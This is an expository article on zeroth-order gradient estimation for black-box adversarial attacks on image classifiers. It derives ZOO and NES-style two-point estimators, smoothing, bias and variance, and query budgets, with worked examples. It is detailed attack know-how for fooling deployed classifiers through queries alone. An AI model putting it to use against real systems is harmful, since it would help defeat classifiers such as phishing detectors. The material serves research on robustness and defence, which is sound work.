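# Zeroth-order optimisation in black-box attacks: estimating gradients, choosing steps and projecting onto norm balls

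## What problem does a black-box attacker solve?

Zeroth-order optimisation methods minimise a function using only its values, not its derivatives. Statisticians and engineers have used them since the 1950s on systems they can measure but cannot write down as a formula. Since 2017, researchers in machine-learning security have also used them to build adversarial examples, which are inputs that closely resemble an ordinary input but make a trained model give a different answer.

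Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which take in an image and return a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) started with a photograph that the Inception-v3 network, a classifier with 1,000 classes, labelled "bagel" with 97.0% confidence. They altered the pixels slightly until the network's top answer was "grand piano", a class that had started at 0.0006%, although a person would still see a bagel.

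In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the earliest known cases to 1988 and describes work from 2004 against spam filters. In 2013 two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, independently found that they could attack a model effectively by running gradient-based optimisation against it. This method requires access to the model's internals, and much of the later research concerns attackers who lack that access.

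### What the attacker can see

NIST classifies attackers by what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute derivatives. A black-box attacker has only the interface that ordinary users have, and receives one answer for each input it submits. With score access, the answer contains a score for every class, either as probabilities that sum to one or as logits, the raw numbers from which the network computes those probabilities. With label-only access, the answer is only the highest-scoring class, so the attacker needs an additional method to estimate anything like a score. Chen and colleagues add a "no-box" case, where the attacker cannot query the system at all and must hope that an example built against another model also works on the target.

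Basic zeroth-order attacks assume score access, but *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) treats label-only access as the most practical threat model, because many deployed systems return only labels. Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. NIST cites a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. This is one case, but it suggests that researchers have documented optimisation-based attacks far better in the laboratory than outside it.

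### The attack loss and the budget

The attacker needs a single number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, use the margin between classes. Write s_j(x′) for the score of class j on the altered image x′, and y for the true class. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, and the attack loss is

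f(x′) = s_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} s_j(x′).

The second term is the score of the strongest rival. The loss is positive while the true class leads, and it drops below zero when a rival overtakes, at which point the attack has succeeded. A targeted attack must produce one chosen class h, so its loss is the lead that the best other class holds over h:

f(x′) = max_{j≠h} s_j(x′) − s_h(x′).

The runner-up for the bagel photograph was "guillotine", at 1.15%. Computed from probabilities, the untargeted loss starts at 0.970 − 0.0115 = 0.9585 and the targeted loss for "grand piano" at 0.969994. If a change to the pixels doubles the piano's probability from 0.0006% to 0.0012%, the attacker has made real progress, but the targeted loss falls by only 0.000006. Chen and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of each probability before subtracting, a step they call essential to their attack. The targeted loss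 then starts at about 12.0, and the same doubling lowers it by 0.69. Logarithms preserve the order of the scores, so success still means a loss below zero.

The altered image must also stay close to the original x. Usually it must lie in a norm ball around x, the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε, where the attacker's budget ε is the largest distance allowed. The l_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every coordinate. The l_∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate.

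An l_∞ budget limits how far each coordinate can move, while an l_2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so each image has 268,203 coordinates. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an l_∞ budget of 0.05 lets every coordinate move by up to 0.05, about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Moving every coordinate that far gives an l_2 distance of 0.05 × √268,203, or about 26. An attacker with an l_2 budget of 4 can spread it evenly, moving each coordinate by less than 0.008 (about two steps), or concentrate it by changing 16 coordinates from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone. Neither norm captures exactly what a person notices, and Chen and colleagues call the best measure of similarity an open question.

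The attacker's problem is then to minimise f(x′) over the norm ball while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. Any point in the ball with a loss below zero is enough, so the attacker does not need to find the true minimum.

### What a white-box attacker would do

With the model's internals in hand, the attacker would follow the gradient. The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each of the d coordinates:

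∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x_1, …, ∂f/∂x_d).

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when only that coordinate changes. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

How small the step must be depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes. The smoothness constant L bounds that change: for any two points x and z,

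‖∇f(x) − ∇f(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖.

Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to use. If the attacker predicts f(z) by following a straight line from x with the slope of the gradient there, the error is at most (L/2)‖z − x‖², so halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter. Qin and colleagues assume a finite L in their analysis, as most theory in the field does. This assumption is an idealisation for the margin loss, because f has a kink wherever the strongest rival class changes.

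Projected gradient descent (PGD) combines the gradient step with the budget. Starting from x_0 = x, the attacker repeats

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − η v_t),

where η is the step size, v_t is a direction computed from the gradient, and Π returns any point outside the norm ball to the nearest point inside it. For an l_2 ball, v_t is the gradient divided by its length. For an l_∞ ball, v_t is the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1 in each coordinate, since the fastest way to lower the loss under a cap on each coordinate is to move all of them by the full amount. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, write the same method with a plus sign, because they maximise the classifier's error where the margin formulation minimises f.

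A white-box attacker can get the gradient with little computation. Nesterov recalls a result from the early 1980s that, for any function built from an explicit sequence of differentiable operations, a program can compute all the partial derivatives with at most four times the computation needed to evaluate the function itself. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, exploits this. For Inception-v3, computing all 268,203 derivatives takes about as much computation as a few evaluations.

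### The price of one gradient without internals

A black-box attacker can still measure derivatives one at a time. Let e_i be the vector with a one in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and let μ be a small probing distance. The forward difference

(f(x + μe_i) − f(x)) / μ

approximates the i-th entry of the gradient. The value f(x) serves for every coordinate, so the full gradient takes one query at x and one more for each coordinate, d + 1 in all. On Inception-v3 that makes 268,204 queries. Central differences, which probe on both sides of x, are more accurate and take 2d, or 536,406.

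Chen and colleagues say that evaluating such a network once takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Even at ten milliseconds per query, with queries run one after another, a single forward-difference gradient takes about 45 minutes, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. A hundred steps would take almost 27 million queries. NIST calls the number of queries the primary challenge of black-box attacks and says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 for a whole attack. With 1,000 queries, an attacker working coordinate by coordinate could estimate less than half a percent of one gradient.

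### ZOO

Before 2017 the usual black-box attack avoided the problem by going through a substitute. The attacker queried the target, trained a private copy on the answers, ran a white-box attack on the copy and hoped that the result would also fool the original. Chen and colleagues worked on the target directly. Their attack, ZOO, borrows its objective from the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner, which has no fixed budget. It minimises

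‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′),

with f cut off at zero so that, once the attack succeeds, only the distortion remains to reduce. The constant c sets the exchange rate between staying close and fooling the model. Distortion is thus a price in ZOO, where in PGD it is a limit. Ilyas and colleagues later described ZOO as a PGD-based attack, which blurs this difference.

ZOO uses coordinate descent to avoid estimating the full gradient. Each iteration picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their derivatives by central differences with a probing distance of 0.0001, and moves only those coordinates. The size of each move is set by Adam, which uses running averages of past derivatives. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which adds an estimate of curvature, but it was generally slower and left larger distortions.

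They tested ZOO on small images of handwritten digits from MNIST, small colour photographs from CIFAR10 and large photographs from ImageNet. The table gives the share of successful attacks, followed by the average l_2 distortion. The substitute column shows results from running the Carlini–Wagner attack on the private copy.

| Test | White-box attack | ZOO with Adam | Substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
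| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 1.50 | 33.3%, 3.61 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%, 2.01 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 26.7%, 5.27 |
| CIFAR10, untargeted | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.20 | 25.3%, 2.97 |
| CIFAR10, targeted | 100%, 0.38 | 96.8%, 0.40 | 5.3%, 5.74 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100%, 0.37 | 88.9%, 1.20 | not attempted |

On small images, then, losing the gradient did little except slow the attack. Each untargeted attack took about three times as long on MNIST and 17 times as long on CIFAR10. The substitutes did badly even though they had the same architecture as their targets, an advantage a real attacker might not have. A cruder one-step attack on the substitute fooled the CIFAR10 target 76.1% of the time, but it used a much larger perturbation.

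ImageNet was harder, so Chen and colleagues searched over a 32 by 32 colour pattern (3,072 numbers) and enlarged it to full size before adding it to the image. They capped each attack at 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. They point out that this comes to 192,000 derivative estimates, fewer than the number of coordinates in the image. But each estimate takes two queries, so an attack that reached the cap used about 384,000, more than a complete forward-difference gradient requires. ZOO could use those queries for many small updates, around 60 for each of the 3,072 numbers, whereas the naive method would have finished only one step.

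Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult image, the bagel, on which the untargeted attack had failed. They enlarged the search pattern in stages to 128 by 128 and sampled more often from the regions that had already changed most. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries, and the full run took about 260 minutes. The attack failed without the staged enlargement. The result shows that a hard targeted attack was possible, but a single image gives little evidence of how often one would work.

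### An older way to probe

ZOO measured one coordinate at a time, although optimisers had known an alternative for decades. The research that led to it began with Kiefer and Wolfowitz, who in 1952 published a method for finding the maximum of a function of one variable from noisy measurements. *A companion for the Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Blum stochastic approximation algorithm* credits Blum with extending the method to several variables in 1954. The method measures the function slightly to either side of the current point, forms a difference quotient and moves accordingly. With several variables it does this for each in turn, so the number of measurements grows with the dimension, as does the attacker's number of queries.

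*Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992) addressed this problem by perturbing all the variables at once, at random, so that two measurements are enough to estimate the whole gradient, whatever the dimension. Spall's *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (1998) reports that, under reasonably general conditions, this method reaches the same statistical accuracy as coordinate-wise differences in the same number of iterations, with 1/p as many measurements, where p is the number of variables. In one field test, it took about four minutes on a desktop computer to locate a buried object from electrical readings, while the coordinate-wise method would have taken an estimated six to seven hours.

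Theory about how dimension affects the number of iterations came later. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, credit it to work that Nesterov circulated in 2011 and that Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) published as a journal article. Nesterov's methods probe along a random Gaussian direction. He proved that, on convex functions, they usually need at most n times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods, where n is the number of variables.

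That bound is less encouraging than Spall's, because n times as many iterations at two queries each bring the total to the same order as for coordinate-wise differences, which take n + 1 queries per iteration. But Nesterov bounds the worst case over a class of functions with exact values, while Spall compares long-run accuracy, typically with noisy measurements. An attacker also has reason to prefer random directions because the attack can stop as soon as f falls below zero, and random directions allow earlier steps. On Inception-v3, a random-direction attack can take its first step after two queries, while full coordinate-wise PGD needs 268,204.

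Attackers adopted the random version. By 2021 Qin and colleagues called zeroth-order optimisation the mainstream of black-box attacks, and they described as widely used an estimator that probes along a Gaussian direction. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still presents gradient estimation as one of two common approaches to attacks with score access, alongside random search.

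## How can scores alone reveal a gradient?

A forward difference works along any direction, so the attacker can choose one that moves every pixel at once. Let u be a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The attacker adds μu to the image, queries the model there, and computes

(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ.

If μ is small, the loss is almost a straight line between x and x + μu, and the quotient is close to the slope of f along u. That slope is the inner product of the gradient with u:

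∇f(x)ᵀu = u_1 ∂f/∂x_1 + … + u_d ∂f/∂x_d.

By the smoothness bound, the quotient misses the slope by at most (L/2)μ‖u‖².

### From one slope to d derivatives

A slope is a single number, while the gradient has d entries. The two-point estimator bridges the gap by multiplying the measured slope by u itself:

g(x, u) = ((f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ) u.

To see why this works, replace the quotient with the exact slope and look at entry i of the product. Writing ∂_j f for ∂f/∂x_j, that entry is

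u_i (u_1 ∂_1 f + … + u_d ∂_d f) = u_i² ∂_i f + Σ_{j≠i} u_i u_j ∂_j f.

The attacker wants ∂_i f, but the sum on the right adds terms from all the other pixels. Each Gaussian number has mean zero and variance one, so u_i² averages to 1. The numbers are independent, so u_i u_j averages to zero whenever i and j differ. Averaged over many draws of u, the sum therefore approaches zero and the whole expression approaches ∂_i f. In matrix form, the product is uuᵀ∇f(x), and its mean is ∇f(x) because the mean of uuᵀ is the identity matrix.

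The attacker attributes the change in the loss to every pixel in proportion to how much that pixel changed. Most of this attribution is wrong for any single random direction u, but the errors have random signs and average out over many directions.

The random vector u does not have to be Gaussian. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) requires only that the mean of uuᵀ be the identity, and a vector of random signs, +1 or −1 in each entry, also meets that condition. Spall's estimates divide by each entry of the random vector, while the Gaussian estimator multiplies by it, but the two operations give the same result when every entry is +1 or −1.

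Even one draw of u is of some use. The inner product of the estimate uuᵀ∇f with the gradient is (∇fᵀu)², which is never negative. The vector u is as likely to point uphill as downhill, but multiplying it by the measured slope reverses it when it points downhill. If the slope is accurate, a small enough step against the estimate therefore lowers the loss, unless u is perpendicular to the gradient.

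### A worked example

The function f(x) = x_1² + 3x_2 has value 1 and true gradient (2, 3) at the point (1, 0). If μ is 0.1 and the first direction is (1, −1), the probe lands on (1.1, −0.1), where f is 1.21 − 0.3 = 0.91. The difference is −0.09, and dividing by μ gives −0.9. Multiplying by the direction gives the estimate (−0.9, 0.9), whose first entry has the wrong sign.

A second direction, (0.5, 1), puts the probe at (1.05, 0.1), where f is 1.4025. The quotient is 4.025 and the estimate is (2.0125, 4.025). The average of the two estimates is (0.55625, 2.4625), which is closer to (2, 3) than the first estimate but still far from it.

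The estimate is off because two directions are too few. Averaged over these two, uuᵀ is the matrix with rows (0.625, −0.25) and (−0.25, 1), which is not yet the identity. The forward differences also got the slopes slightly wrong, since the exact values are −1 and 4, but exact slopes would have given an average of (0.5, 2.5), which is marginally further from the true gradient.

Attackers therefore average over q directions:

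ĝ(x) = (1/q) Σ_{i=1}^{q} ((f(x + μu_i) − f(x)) / μ) u_i.

*A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this formula as an average but omits the factor 1/q, so using its version with 50 directions gives an estimate 50 times too long. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) includes the factor.

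### The gradient of a blurred loss

So far the argument has treated the loss as a straight line over the length of the probe. Without that approximation, the estimator still has an exact mean, which is the gradient of a slightly different function. Define the smoothed loss as the average of f over Gaussian noise around the input:

f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu)].

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) calls this a Gaussian-blurred version of the original. A larger μ widens the blur.

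Nesterov proves the result with a change of variable. Write y = x + μu for the point the attacker queries. Then y has a Gaussian density centred on x, which is a constant times exp(−‖y − x‖²/(2μ²)). Call it p(y; x). The smoothed loss becomes

f_μ(x) = ∫ f(y) p(y; x) dy.

Here x appears only in the density, so differentiating with respect to x leaves f(y) untouched. The derivative of the density is p(y; x)(y − x)/μ², and y − x equals μu, which gives

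∇f_μ(x) = ∫ f(y) ((y − x)/μ²) p(y; x) dy = E[f(x + μu) u] / μ.

The last step is to subtract f(x). Since f(x) does not depend on u, and u has mean zero, E[f(x)u] is zero and the subtraction changes nothing:

∇f_μ(x) = E[((f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ) u].

The right-hand side is the mean of the two-point estimator, so the estimator is unbiased for the gradient of f_μ, whatever the size of μ. Gasnikov and colleagues call this "the central shift in perspective", from approximating the gradient of f to sampling the gradient of f_μ without bias.

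The proof never differentiates f, so the kinks in the margin loss do not invalidate it. Suppose that along some line the loss is flat up to a kink and then rises with slope 1. At the kink f has no derivative, but f_μ has slope ½, the average of the slopes on the two sides. If f has a gradient almost everywhere and no jumps, ∇f_μ(x) can also be written as the mean of ∇f(x + μu), the true gradient averaged over the points the attacker might have probed. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026) uses this form in its proofs.

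In the worked example, the blur does not change the gradient. Averaging (x_1 + μu_1)² gives x_1² + μ², so f_μ is f plus 0.01, and its gradient at (1, 0) is still (2, 3). Nesterov notes that smoothing shifts any quadratic function by a constant. The errors in the two forward slopes would therefore average out over enough samples, even with μ held at 0.1. For other functions, the gradients of f_μ and f generally differ by an amount that shrinks with μ.

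Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so, as Gasnikov and colleagues point out, f must be defined everywhere, or at least well beyond the region of interest. Images do not quite meet this requirement, because a pixel cannot be darker than black. If the attacker clips each probe to the valid range before sending it, the proof still holds, but for the blurred version of the clipped loss. A pixel that is already black then changes in only about half of the probes.

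### Removing the bias altogether

Ma and Huang show that an attacker could estimate the gradient of f itself without bias, at the price of more queries per direction. Choose probing distances μ_1, μ_2, … that shrink towards zero, and let D_n be the forward quotient at distance μ_n. The exact slope is the limit of these quotients, which is the first quotient plus all the later corrections:

∇f(x)ᵀu = D_1 + (D_2 − D_1) + (D_3 − D_2) + …

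The method cannot query infinitely many points, so it draws one correction at random, picking number n with probability p_n, and divides it by p_n to make up for the ones it skipped. The resulting estimate, D_1 + (D_{n+1} − D_n)/p_n, has the exact slope as its mean if f is smooth enough and the distances have a finite sum. It needs queries at x and at three points along u.

In the example, the quotient along (1, −1) at distance μ is −1 + μ. If the distances start at 0.1 and halve each time, correction n is −0.1/2ⁿ. Dividing it by its probability, p_n = 1/2ⁿ, gives −0.1, so every draw gives −0.9 − 0.1 = −1, the exact slope. The draws all agree because the function is quadratic; on most functions, the random choice of n adds scatter. Ma and Huang tested the idea on synthetic losses and on fine-tuning language models, where it beat standard estimators. The gain is less clear for an attacker,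 because a smaller μ also reduces the bias and needs no extra queries.

### The same formula from evolution strategies

Many attack papers reach the estimator by another route and call it NES, for natural evolution strategies. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, start from a population of candidate solutions, as in evolutionary algorithms, but describe the population by a probability distribution π(z | θ) with adjustable parameters θ. The goal is to change θ so that samples from the distribution score better on average. That average is

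J(θ) = ∫ f(z) π(z | θ) dz.

Its gradient comes from what they call the log-likelihood trick. Since the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π,

∇J(θ) = ∫ f(z) ∇π(z | θ) dz = ∫ f(z) π(z | θ) ∇log π(z | θ) dz = E[f(z) ∇log π(z | θ)].

The last expression is an average over samples, so the algorithm can estimate it from scores alone.

Now let the distribution be a Gaussian centred on the current image x, with the same spread μ in every coordinate, and let θ be just the centre x. Then log π is a constant minus ‖z − x‖²/(2μ²), and its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/μ². A sample has the form z = x + μu, so this gradient is u/μ. Substituting it gives

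∇J(x) = E[f(x + μu) u] / μ,

which is the formula from the change of variable. The agreement is no coincidence. J is f_μ under another name, and both derivations move the derivative from the unknown loss to the known density.

The word "natural" refers to a correction that makes almost no difference in attacks. Wierstra and colleagues multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the distribution changes when its parameters change. *Mirror Natural Evolution Strategies* (2019) gives the part of that matrix for the distribution's centre as the inverse of the covariance. For a fixed spread μ, this part is the identity divided by μ², so the correction multiplies the whole gradient by μ² without changing its direction, just as a change of step size would. The correction matters much more when the algorithm also adjusts the spread, as in the original method,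 because plain gradient updates then become unstable as the distribution narrows. Salimans and colleagues found no benefit from adjusting the spread and kept it fixed.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used that fixed-spread version to attack image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. They call it an unbiased gradient estimator. It is unbiased for the gradient of the blurred loss, but in general only approximately unbiased for the gradient of the loss itself.

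The same estimator appears in reinforcement learning, where a program tries random actions and shifts towards those that earned more. A standard method called REINFORCE subtracts a baseline from each reward to reduce the variance. Qiu and colleagues prove that the forward-difference estimator is identical to REINFORCE with a single Gaussian action and f(x) as the baseline. Salimans and colleagues had already noted the similarity, but the exact match is useful to an attacker because it shows that any number chosen independently of u could replace f(x) without changing the estimator's mean.

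### What to subtract

The simplest choice is to subtract nothing, which leaves the one-point form

(f(x + μu) / μ) u.

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004) needed a one-point estimator in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* because the function in their problem changes after every evaluation and so cannot be queried twice. An attacker can query a fixed classifier repeatedly and has good reason to avoid the one-point estimator. In the worked example, the two one-point estimates are (9.1, −9.1) and (7.0125, 14.025), and their average is (8.05625, 2.4625), whose first entry should be 2.

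The excess comes from the height of the loss, not its slope. Each one-point estimate equals the forward estimate plus (f(x)/μ)u, here 10u. These extra terms cancel over many draws, but after two draws the first entries of u average 0.75, so the excess is 7.5. Halving μ would double it. Liu and colleagues say the one-point form is uncommon in practice because of its variance. Subtracting f(x) takes one query and removes the excess from every direction.

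The third form is the central difference along u:

((f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)) / (2μ)) u.

The central-difference estimate also has mean ∇f_μ(x). It is the average of the forward and backward differences, which have the same mean because u and −u are equally likely. The NES literature derives the same estimate from mirrored (or antithetic) sampling, in which the algorithm evaluates each u together with −u. Averaging the one-point estimates for such a pair gives the central difference, and f(x) cancels without the attacker having to query it.

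What changes is the quality of each sample. Expanding f on both sides of x gives

f(x ± μu) = f(x) ± μ∇f(x)ᵀu + (μ²/2)uᵀHu ± …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The height f(x) and the curvature term have the same sign on both sides, so subtraction removes them along with every other even-order term. For a quadratic function nothing remains but the slope, as *Towards Fast LLM Fine-tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (2025) notes. In the example, the second probe along (1, −1) lands on (0.9, 0.1), where f is 1.11. The central slope is (0.91 − 1.11)/0.2 = −1 exactly, where the forward difference gave −0.9.

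Along fixed coordinate axes, central differences reduce a systematic error that forward differences would repeat every time. Along Gaussian directions, the curvature error already averages to zero because u and −u are equally likely. Central differences cancel it within each pair rather than over many draws, which reduces the scatter of the estimates but leaves their bias unchanged.

### Directions of fixed length

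Some attackers draw u uniformly from the unit sphere, so that every direction has length 1. The squares of the d entries then add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The mean of uuᵀ is the identity divided by d, and the estimator needs a factor of d to compensate:

(d/μ) (f(x + μu) − f(x)) u.

The shape of the blur also changes, to a solid ball of radius μ. Flaxman and colleagues show that the mean of this estimator is the gradient of f's average over that ball, even though all the probes lie on its surface. In one dimension, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The unit sphere is then the two points +1 and −1, and the unit ball is the interval between them. The average of f from x − μ to x + μ is an integral divided by 2μ, so its derivative is (f(x + μ) − f(x − μ))/(2μ), which depends only on the two endpoints. In d dimensions, Stokes' theorem relates the ball to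 its surface in the same way, and the factor d comes from the ratio of the ball's volume to its surface area, μ/d. The proof also holds when f has kinks.

The same μ gives very different probe distances in the two versions. A Gaussian vector has length close to √d, which is about 518 for an Inception-v3 image. With μ = 0.001, a Gaussian probe therefore moves the image an l_2 distance of roughly 0.52, while a probe on the unit sphere moves it only 0.001. If the attacker using the sphere raises μ to about 0.52 to match, the two formulas give almost the same estimates, because the factor d in the sphere formula offsets its larger μ and shorter vector. Drawing from a sphere of radius √d, as Ma and Huang do in their variance analysis, removes the need for the factor. Sampling from a sphere also has the practical advantage that no probe lands further away than the chosen radius.

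### Lost factors

Authors often drop the constants in these formulas. Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-Free Optimization Methods*, print the estimator of Flaxman and colleagues without its factor of d. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that Salimans and colleagues left the ½ out of the central difference in their implementation. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) also omits the ½, but states that its estimate is therefore twice the gradient.

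Omitting the scale factor does not change the direction of the estimate, so it does not affect an attacker who uses only the signs of the estimate's entries, as in PGD with an l_∞ budget. An attacker who multiplies the estimate itself by a step size will take steps that are too long or too short by the missing factor. Step sizes from two papers are therefore comparable only if their estimators have the same scale.

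### Counting the queries

The forward form uses one query at x, shared by all q directions, plus one more for each direction. The central form uses two queries per direction.

| Form | Queries for q directions | With q = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One-point | q | 50 |
| Forward difference | q + 1 | 51 |
| Central difference | 2q | 100 |
| Forward difference along every coordinate | d + 1 | 268,204 |

The attacker usually needs the query at x anyway, to check whether the current image already fools the model. With central differences, adding that check brings the total to 2q + 1 queries. Qiu and colleagues avoid the query at x by using the average of recent scores as the baseline.

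Papers also count samples differently. In the main text of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, n is the number of points in the population, half of them mirror images of the other half, so an estimate takes n queries, but in the paper's printed algorithm n is the number of directions, so an estimate takes 2n queries.

For a fixed number of queries, the forward form covers almost twice as many directions. With 100 queries, an attacker can measure 99 slopes with some curvature error or 50 slopes without it. When μ is small enough to make that error negligible, measuring more directions usually helps more than removing the error. The example suggested this, since exact slopes did not improve an average over two directions.

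In the first three rows, the number of queries per estimate does not depend on d. An attacker with 1,000 queries can make 19 forward estimates from 50 directions each. But each estimate is a weighted sum of 50 random vectors in a 268,203-dimensional space, and its only information about the gradient comes from the 50 slopes used to compute it.

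## How far is the estimate from the true gradient?

The estimate ĝ misses the true gradient for two separate reasons. Its mean is ∇f_μ, the gradient of the blurred loss, and the gap between ∇f_μ and ∇f is the bias. Any single estimate also scatters around that mean, because the attacker samples only q directions. The scatter averages to zero, so the mean squared error splits cleanly into squared bias and variance:

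E‖ĝ − ∇f‖² = ‖∇f_μ − ∇f‖² + E‖ĝ − ∇f_μ‖².

Liu and colleagues note that only the variance depends on the number of directions, so averaging over more of them cannot reduce the bias. A smaller μ reduces the bias but leaves most of the variance.

### Bias

The blur changes the values of the loss as well as its slopes. If f is smooth with constant L, then f(x + μu) differs from f(x) + μ∇f(x)ᵀu by at most (L/2)μ²‖u‖². Averaged over u, the slope term vanishes and ‖u‖² becomes d, which gives

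|f_μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ μ²Ld/2.

A loss with kinks may have no finite L but still be Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most M times the distance moved. The gap is then at most μM√d, because the average length of u is at most √d. Gasnikov and colleagues give both bounds. For Inception-v3 with μ = 0.001, the smooth bound is 0.134L and the Lipschitz bound is 0.518M. Halving μ reduces the smooth bound to a quarter of its value and the Lipschitz bound to half.

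For the gradients, recall that ∇f_μ(x) is the average of ∇f(x + μu). Each probed gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most Lμ‖u‖, so the bias is at most Lμ√d, a bound that appears in Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. It is usually pessimistic, because it allows for the gradient to drift the same way at every probed point. On a loss with enough derivatives, the drift at x + μu largely cancels the drift at x − μu. Expanding entry i of the gradient shows what remains:

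∂_i f(x + μu) = ∂_i f + μ Σ_j u_j ∂_i∂_j f + (μ²/2) Σ_{j,k} u_j u_k ∂_i∂_j∂_k f + …

The term in μ averages to zero. In the next term, u_j u_k averages to 1 when j = k and to zero otherwise, so

∇f_μ(x) − ∇f(x) = (μ²/2) ∇(∂_1²f + … + ∂_d²f) + …

The bias therefore depends only on third and higher derivatives. A quadratic has none, so smoothing left the gradient unchanged in the worked example. For x_1³ + 3x_2, the true gradient at (1, 0) is (3, 3) and the smoothed gradient is (3 + 3μ², 3). The first entry of the smoothed gradient is 3.03 when μ = 0.1 and 3.0075 when μ = 0.05.

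If the matrix of second derivatives changes by at most K times the distance moved, the bias is at most Kμ²d/2. Berahas and colleagues give the bound as Kμ²d, which is also valid but twice as large.

Neither gradient bound holds near a kink. The function |x| has slope 1 just to the right of zero, but at x = μ/10 the slope of its smoothed version f_μ is only about 0.08, however small μ is. The margin loss has kinks, and so do many networks. Lei, Pong and colleagues (2024), in *Subdifferentially Polynomially Bounded Functions and Gaussian Smoothing-Based Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove that f_μ and the formula for its gradient remain valid for a broad class of functions that includes networks with the common activation functions. They relate ∇f_μ to averages of the gradients near x, since the gradient at x may not exist. Using an average does an attacker little harm, because a step covers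 some distance and the average slope along the way matters more than the slope at one point.

### Variance

Suppose μ is so small that every measured slope is exact. One direction then gives the estimate g = (∇fᵀu)u, whose squared length is (∇fᵀu)²‖u‖². The distribution of u looks the same from every angle, so the axes can be turned until the gradient lies along the first one. Then ∇fᵀu is ‖∇f‖u_1, and

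E‖g‖² = ‖∇f‖² E[u_1²(u_1² + … + u_d²)] = (3 + d − 1)‖∇f‖² = (d + 2)‖∇f‖².

The 3 is the mean of u_1⁴ for a standard Gaussian number, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1. Subtracting the squared length of the mean, ‖∇f‖², leaves a variance of (d + 1)‖∇f‖². Averaging q independent directions divides it by q:

variance of ĝ = (d + 1)‖∇f‖²/q.

The smoothing parameter μ no longer appears in the expression. This scatter comes from the choice of directions, so it would remain even if the attacker measured every slope exactly. Berahas and colleagues derive the same expression for linear functions, where it holds exactly at any μ.

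With a larger μ, curvature adds to the scatter. Chen and Wild (2015), in *Randomized Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Convex Functions*, quote Nesterov's bound on the second moment of the one-direction estimate:

E‖g‖² ≤ 2(d + 4)‖∇f‖² + (μ²L²/2)(d + 6)³.

The last term shrinks with μ² but grows with d³, so for images it is huge unless μ is very small or the loss is nearly flat in most directions. The d³ arises because each slope can be wrong by (L/2)μ‖u‖², and the estimator multiplies that error by u, whose length is about √d. The bound uses the square of this product. At μ = 0 the bound is about twice the exact value, because the proof allows for the slope and the curvature error to reinforce each other.

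For Inception-v3 and 50 directions, the variance is about 5,364‖∇f‖². The typical error is the square root of that, 73 times the length of the gradient itself. An attacker who simply guessed zero would be off by only one gradient length. With a single direction and exact slopes, the squared error is

‖g − ∇f‖² = ‖∇f‖² + (∇fᵀu)²(‖u‖² − 2),

so the estimate is further from the gradient than zero is whenever ‖u‖² exceeds 2, which is practically certain in high dimensions.

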